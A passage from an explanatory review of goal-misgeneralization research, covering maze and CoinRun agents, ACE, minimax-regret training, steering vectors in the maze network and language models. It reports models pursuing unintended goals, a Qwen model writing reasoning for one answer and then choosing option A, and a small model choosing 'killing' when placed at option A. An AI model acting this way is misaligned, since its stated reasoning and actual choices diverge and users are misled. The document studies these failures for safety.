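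Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another preferred purple lines and did worse than random when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Both agents would have looked normal in training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one model's behaviour may no longer hold after it is retrained with a new seed, and that training hundreds of copies to check is infeasible for the largest models.

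These preferences still have some order. Brown and Young trained 108 agents, each in one or two stages, to reach an object of a given colour and shape. They then offered every agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 possible pairs. A single score per object for each agent predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to set the scores, a level of consistency that training had not required.

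The agent also kept preferences from the first stage through the second, even for features that no longer earned reward. When the two goals shared a colour or shape, reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences. The latest reward alone is therefore not enough to predict what such an agent will do in a new maze.

### Attempts to prevent the failure

Shah and colleagues suggested several remedies. One is to keep track of all the goals that fit the training data and defer to a human when those goals would lead to different actions. Another is to make training more varied. Later researchers tried a version of each of these two.

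The first approach resembles ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which Armstrong and colleagues tested on CoinRun. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at one image representing each candidate and picked the coin reward. The agent then trained with that reward for 100,000 more steps on levels with randomly placed coins.

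| CoinRun policy | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mix of rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

The full version beat the standard agent by 12.57 percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a more than fourfold improvement, based on how far each agent exceeded the crude rightward policy, not how many coins it collected. In one level, the standard agent jumped endlessly against the end wall, while the ACE agent turned back for the coin.

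The comparison with the original experiment is uneven, because Langosco's agents never saw a test level before being scored. ACE had images of such levels, extra practice on them and, in its best version, a human answer to the question that the training data left open. The algorithm is also proprietary, so others can't easily find out which of these advantages mattered most. The result is relevant to DeepMind's capability condition because it suggests that a CoinRun agent can quickly learn to seek coins once it has a suitable reward. The extra practice was tiny compared with the 200 million steps that the standard agent trained for.

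Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, took the second approach and tried to find the informative training levels automatically. Their method relies on regret, the gap between what a policy earns in a level and what the best possible policy would earn there:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is policy $\pi$'s expected reward in level $\theta$, with later rewards counting for less. An agent that runs past the coin has high regret in levels where the coin is somewhere unusual.

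Their first theorem explains why ordinary training can fail to prevent the problem. Suppose that the proxy and the true goal call for different behaviour in a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels, and that total reward in a level ranges from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Real training never reaches the exact optimum. If it can stop anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best average score, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, then it can end with the proxy-pursuing policy, though the theorem doesn't show that it will.

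The second theorem concerns minimax regret training, in which an adversary picks the levels where the policy's regret is highest and the policy learns to reduce that regret. In the basic set-up, the policy sees the whole level, so some policy is optimal everywhere and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of zero has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of the available levels, including the mix it meets after training. The guarantee assumes that developers can generate the unusual levels and that the reward is still correct in them.

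Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small grid games. In two, one with cheese in a corner and the other a version of Keys and Chests, agents given ordinary training misgeneralized until about 10% of levels separated the proxy from the true goal. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. The 2% that had sharply reduced the failure in CoinRun therefore doesn't hold for every environment.

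In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly at 1% of levels. The most advanced method stored high-regret levels, made small edits to them and calculated the best possible score exactly. It was robust in all three games at every non-zero fraction tested, down to one level in 100,000.

That exact calculation is rarely possible outside simple games. The more realistic methods estimated a level's best possible score from the agent's highest score there, and they failed when informative levels were very rare. In Keys and Chests, the same level-editing method did worse than ordinary training when it relied on these estimates. An agent rarely scores well by luck in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated the best possible score in those levels and missed the most useful ones. When training contained no informative levels, the adversary could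 help only if its edits could create them.

### Tests on language models

The closest language-model counterpart to CoinRun is an experiment by Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), reported in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train models on a set where option A was always correct. They tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled. Despite the term "reward hacking" in the title, this is not specification gaming in the sense used here, because every answer that earned the correctness reward was right, and always choosing A scores badly once the options are shuffled.

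Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model dropped from 82% accuracy to 31%, close to chance, and it chose A on 94% of questions, up from 26%. The larger models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family mostly kept solving the problems. Size alone does not explain the difference, because the Llama model was bigger than one of those Qwen models.

Some models could evidently still do the mathematics. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, correctly worked out a price difference of $2, which was option D, and then answered A. A strict check for the right number in the model's written reasoning found this mismatch in 19% of its answers, while a second language model used as a judge found it in 66%. The training schedule may have encouraged the mismatch. The models first practised giving only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and finally reasoning followed by a letter. They may have learned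 to pick A before their reasoning could affect the choice.

This fits DeepMind's definition well, since the models could still solve the problems and competently did something else. It fits Langosco's formal definition less well, because "always answer A" is a fixed rule, and a model that follows it would probably count as a device rather than an agent under the 2022 test.

The habit also spread and was hard to remove in some models. Mishra and colleagues asked a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to choose between a career killing people and one doing honest work. After the biased training, the model chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when killing was option A, and never when it was option B. After 200 further training steps on shuffled questions, it still chose killing 70% of the time when that was option A. This experiment used only one prompt and one small model, but it directly tested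 whether a misgeneralized habit survives corrective training.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a more artificial case. They first taught a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. At first the model played each about half the time. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on identical questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero, because the model now almost always answered as Alice.

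The questions were the same under both labels, so harder material cannot explain the drop. Barzdukas and colleagues explain it with a simplified account that treats a network's behaviour as a weighted mixture of policies, $\pi_w=\sum_i w_i\pi_i$. Reinforcement learning raises the weight of whichever policy scores highest on the training tasks and pushes the weights of the others towards zero, however well they would have done on other tasks. The researchers installed both characters themselves, so the experiment shows that correct rewards can have this effect on a model prepared in this way, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary training prepares models like this.

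In a further version, they labelled tasks by year. Training the model on 2025 tasks improved its performance on those tasks, but it still did poorly on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Training it on 2026 tasks then fixed its performance on those, but not on 2027 tasks. A developer who kept retraining such a model on the latest tasks would see it improve each time, but it would still fail on the next year's tasks.

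## What researchers found inside the maze network

Langosco and colleagues inferred their agents' goals mostly from behaviour. In 2023, Alex Turner, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer looked for the goals inside one of the maze networks. Turner, an alignment researcher, was mentoring the other two at MATS, a training programme for the field. They described the results in a post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) then wrote a paper with the same title.

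Langosco's team had trained 15 maze networks, each with a wider region where the cheese could appear than the last. Turner's team studied the one trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. This network misgeneralized, and the mouse's behavior was easy to follow, but with 3.5 million parameters the network was still hard to understand. It behaves differently from the network behind the best-known maze result, which was trained with the cheese at one fixed spot.

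### What shard theory predicted

Turner also wanted to test shard theory, which he had developed with Quintin Pope. It holds that training gives an agent several influences on its behaviour, called shards, each of which becomes active in situations like those in which it led to reward. In the maze, one shard might pull the agent towards the top-right corner and another towards the cheese, more strongly when the cheese is close to the mouse or the corner. The alternative is that the agent has one fixed objective and plans towards it everywhere. Before publishing their results, the team invited readers to put probabilities on these two possibilities and on "something else weirder".

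In the comments on the post, Turner argued that the 5 × 5 network is a better test than the fixed-spot one. In the 5 × 5 version, an agent that reaches the corner may still have to find the cheese a few squares away. Going to the corner therefore doesn't maximize training reward, yet the network still pursued something like that goal. Turner concluded that this disproves the most confident version of the common view that reinforcement learning selects very strongly for goals that maximize training reward.

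One commenter doubted that anybody held so strong a view. A simpler reply is that heading for the corner and then taking any cheese nearby earns almost all the training reward, so the policy as a whole fits the training data even if neither half does alone. The result is evidence against describing the network by a single short goal such as "go to the corner", but weaker evidence about what training selects for.

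### When the agent went for the cheese

To see what the agent preferred, the team needed mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the top-right corner. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and discarded those that had no decision square or had cheese in the 5 × 5 region where it appeared during training. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

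The common summary that the agent ignores the cheese is accurate for the network trained with cheese at one fixed spot, which never went out of its way for cheese, but wrong for the 5 × 5 agent. In some mazes, the 5 × 5 agent went to neither the cheese nor the corner and settled in a dead end somewhere on the right. The team had expected two goals and at first treated such cases as exceptions, but later decided that the agent's goals were richer than "get the cheese" and "go to the corner".

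Its choices were partly predictable. Someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right in 71.4% of the mazes, while a statistical model using three distances was right in 82.4%. The agent was less likely to take the cheese when

- the cheese was far from the top-right corner in a straight line,
- the walk from the decision square to the cheese was long, or
- the cheese was far from the decision square in a straight line.

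The first distance affected accuracy the most. Removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, whereas removing either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. In one maze the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it did not make a two-square detour for cheese farther away.

The third distance, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, matters most for the theory. An agent that prefers earlier rewards should be affected by the number of steps to the cheese, but not by the straight-line distance through walls. Mini and colleagues take the effect of straight-line distance as a sign that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit of it, as shard theory had predicted. The evidence is thin, however. The two distances from the decision square are strongly correlated (0.886), and in a second set of 10,000 runs the straight-line distance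 did not improve the predictions in some of the regressions. Across the 13 networks trained with regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15, its estimated effect had the expected sign in nine, was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one. The other two distances had the expected sign in all 13.

The post had also reported a fourth factor, the distance from the decision square to the corner, whose effect had a puzzling sign. A reader warned that correlated variables can produce misleading signs, and after further checks the team dropped the factor as a statistical artefact. The team also acknowledged that a single simple but clever objective might still predict the agent's choices. Context clearly affects what the agent does, but these statistics alone cannot show that it contains separate goals.

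### Channels that track the cheese

The network receives a 64 × 64 image of the maze and passes it through 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position. Each layer outputs a stack of grids called channels, and the numbers in them are called activations. Because the filters are small, each position in a channel roughly corresponds to a place in the maze. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16, or 32,768 activations.

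Grietzer looked through these channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the cheese moved, the positive values moved with it. Setting the whole channel to zero slightly weakened the agent's pursuit of cheese without other visible effects. The team inspected the channels visually and found 11 that tracked the cheese.

A channel can track something without affecting the agent's behaviour, so Mini and colleagues tested the 11 channels by running the network on one maze while replacing these channels' activations with those recorded in another. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the replacement should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if the walls differ. If the cheese is in a different place in the other maze, the agent should act as if the cheese were in that place.

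Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from another maze changed the agent's preferred action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour largely through the cheese's position, but they also carry some other information.

A second test averaged its results over every open square in 30 mazes and included 11 randomly chosen channels for comparison. The figures are small because most squares offer no real choice.

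| Channels swapped | Average change in action probabilities, same cheese position | Average change, random cheese position |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Of the channels swapped, only the cheese-tracking ones had a larger effect when the cheese's position changed. But swapping them had a sizeable effect even when the position stayed the same, and Turner thought the results were somewhat weaker than the hypothesis implied. The team may have picked channels that have an unusually large influence on behaviour in general.

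In one experiment, the team set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the position corresponding to a chosen place in the maze, and let the network finish its computation normally. The mouse often went to that place and ignored the real cheese. The team had tuned this value by hand on one maze, but the edit worked on others too.

To measure how well they could redirect the agent, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions leading directly from the start to a target square:

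$$P_{\text{path}}=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability of taking the correct step $a_i$ from square $s_i$, and $t$ is the number of steps. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These averages are not success rates, because an agent that takes each correct step with probability 0.647 has only about a 1.3% chance of walking a ten-step path without an error, though it can also make an error and still arrive later.

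Squares far from the usual route between the bottom-left start and the top-right corner were the hardest to target. A team member roughly guessed that edits would succeed about half the time when targeting the top-left of the largest mazes and about 14% of the time when targeting the bottom-right. Placing real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team did not find.

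### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Turner had an even simpler idea before anyone knew about channel 55. He ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at the start both times, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

$$v_{\text{cheese}}=A_{\text{cheese}}-A_{\text{no cheese}}, \qquad A'=A+\alpha\, v_{\text{cheese}}$$

If a layer had only two activations, and their values were (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it, the cheese vector would be the difference, (1, 1). The real vector has 32,768 entries. Setting $\alpha=-1$ subtracts it from the activations $A$ each time the network chooses an action.

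Subtracting the cheese vector at the starting square trivially gives the activations of a maze without cheese. A more informative test is to subtract it after the agent has moved, when the activations are different. In 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square, and it often continued towards the top right instead. Random numbers of similar size made its behaviour incoherent, so the effect did not come from just any disturbance to the network. Adding the cheese vector did not make the agent seek cheese more.

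Turner (2023), in *Maze-solving agents*, built a second vector based on Grietzer's observation that the agent was drawn more strongly to the top right when the maze had an open path to the extreme corner. Turner opened such a path and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this top-right vector drew the agent to the corner, even in some mazes where it had previously stopped short. Subtracting it had almost no effect, the opposite of what happened with the cheese vector, and Turner could not explain why.

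When the team combined the two edits, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. A top-right vector from one maze often worked in others, though vectors from small mazes could send the agent to odd places in large ones. Multiplying the vector by 20 ruined the agent's behaviour.

The cheese vector also worked on the other networks Langosco's team had trained, except the fixed-spot one, which had no cheese-seeking to remove. The 2 × 2 network was a doubtful case because it rarely went for cheese. The vector's effect is unlikely to be a fluke of one training run, but the networks all share an architecture, a training method and a game.

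### Does the network represent a goal or a belief?

The team described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". A commenter asked why they didn't interpret it as encoding the agent's belief about where the cheese is. An agent can head to a new place because it believes the cheese has moved, even if its motivation to reach the cheese is unchanged.

Grietzer answered that several channels encode the cheese's position but seem to start different computations, each encouraging the agent to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 42 affected a smaller part of the maze than editing channel 55, which gives this explanation some support. But the team admitted they did not yet understand how the rest of the network used any of these channels.

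Turner gave a more philosophical reply. By "motivation" he meant whatever part of the computation draws the agent towards a place that depends on where the cheese is. Under that definition, researchers change the agent's motivation when they change where it "thinks" the cheese is. He added that any motivation must eventually break down into parts that do not look like motivations. That is true, but researchers can still ask which parts register the cheese and which determine how strongly it attracts the agent.

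The evidence supports the commenter's view. Grietzer himself had suggested that subtracting the cheese vector blinds the agent to cheese at one location. This would explain why a vector works in another maze only if the cheese there is within about two squares of its original position, and why adding the vector does nothing, since the agent can already see the cheese. Subtracting the vector gave the same behaviour as removing the cheese in many mazes but not in a few others, so blindness isn't the whole explanation.

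A vector that controlled how much the agent wanted something should work both when added and when subtracted, but neither of these does. The top-right vector could also be affecting the agent's perception, because Turner made it by changing the visible layout of the maze. Some later part of the network evidently uses the cheese's location to direct movement and weighs it against the agent's tendency to go to the corner, but the team did not isolate that part.

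The distinction affects how useful the method could be for controlling more capable systems. The commenter argued that editing a smart agent's beliefs would not reliably make it do something complicated, such as petting every cat in the environment, because its plans would depend on its beliefs in unpredictable ways. Turner agreed that redirecting an advanced AI this way was probably impractical. He was more interested in how training produces goals.

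Even on the belief reading, the work adds to the behavioural experiments. The channels seem to track cheese wherever it is, including in places where the agent tends to pass it by. If so, this network can detect its intended target and still go elsewhere, which behaviour alone could not establish. For CoinRun, by contrast, Trinh and colleagues suspected that the network does not represent the coin at all.

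### From mazes to language models

After the cheese vector worked, Turner conjectured that subtracting similar vectors could change important properties of language models, perhaps even remove a tendency to deceive. In January 2023 he gave a 60% chance that such edits could quickly modify a language model's values. He lowered this to 35% when other vectors failed in the maze and raised it to 65% after further results.

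In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) tried the idea on GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They wrote that they had first developed the method in the maze network. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and recorded the activations at one layer. They then subtracted one set from the other, multiplied the difference by a chosen strength, and added the result to the model's activations as it processed a user's text. Given "I hate you because", the steered model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

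A vector made from the word "weddings" raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90% at the best layer. It had almost no effect on a test of general knowledge. In a later version of the paper, the team steered OPT, a language model from Meta, from positive towards negative sentiment. Its success score rose from 0.175 to 0.432, but a measure of disfluency also rose, from about 9 to 24.

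Steering predates the maze work. Researchers had long added a "smile" direction to image generators. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues used a separate classifier to adjust a language model's activations, and in 2022 Subramani and colleagues searched for steering vectors by optimization. Li and colleagues independently developed a related method for making models more truthful. Work on a "truth vector" in language models inspired the cheese vector. Turner's team added a quick way to get a vector from as few as two prompts, without optimization.

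In 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration model steered to focus on the Golden Gate Bridge. Turner then returned to the maze post to claim credit for predicting how important such methods would be, and argued that other researchers cited his team's work too little. His forecast was good, but the earlier methods make it hard to tell how much the maze work influenced later steering.

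The maze work's direct influence is clearest in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which Turner co-authored. Rimsky and colleagues average the differences in activations over many pairs of examples, such as factual and made-up answers, and add or subtract the resulting vector to increase or reduce a behaviour. Unlike the maze vectors, theirs are meant to work whether added or subtracted.

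Researchers are still refining the technique. *Angular Steering* (2025) controls behaviour by rotating activations, and *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) aims for better results with less steering. Both cite the work of Turner and his collaborators. The method is now used well beyond the study of goal misgeneralization, but its success in language models is not evidence that the maze team had found a goal in the network.

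### Agents with several targets

Some readers thought the maze network was too weak to show how more capable agents make decisions, and asked whether a stronger one would learn to plan a route explicitly. A member of the team thought this very unlikely without a substantial change of architecture, because search is awkward to implement in a deep convolutional network. Other kinds of agent can apparently learn to search. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a post about a transformer-based agent in the game Craftax, cites research by Taufeeque, Bush and their colleagues on an agent that had learned to plan many steps ahead by searching from both ends of the problem. That agent's environment made it infeasible to test whether researchers could give it a new target.

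A later master's project studied how a network chooses among several targets. It used Heist, another Procgen game, in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, opens the matching locks and then reaches a gem. The network had five convolutional layers instead of 15. When the student removed the locks so that the agent could go straight to the gem, the agent still collected the blue key first about 93% of the time. This resembles Keys and Chests, where agents kept collecting keys they did not need.

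The student found no equivalent of the cheese channels in this agent's network. The same channels responded to all three keys and the gem, at different levels of activation. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go for the green key first in 94% of trials, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key in 52%. Edits modelled on the maze vectors were much less effective.

The student proposes that strongly negative activations mark the regions the agent has yet to visit, and that they rise towards zero as it collects each object. Raising all the activations would then imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. In a direct test, setting the activations to zero in three arms of a four-armed maze sent the agent to the remaining arm every time. The explanation fits the red key less well, because lowering the activations should not imitate a later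 stage. Most of the results come from one saved copy of one small network, but they show that an agent with more than one thing to collect need not have the tidy cheese channels.
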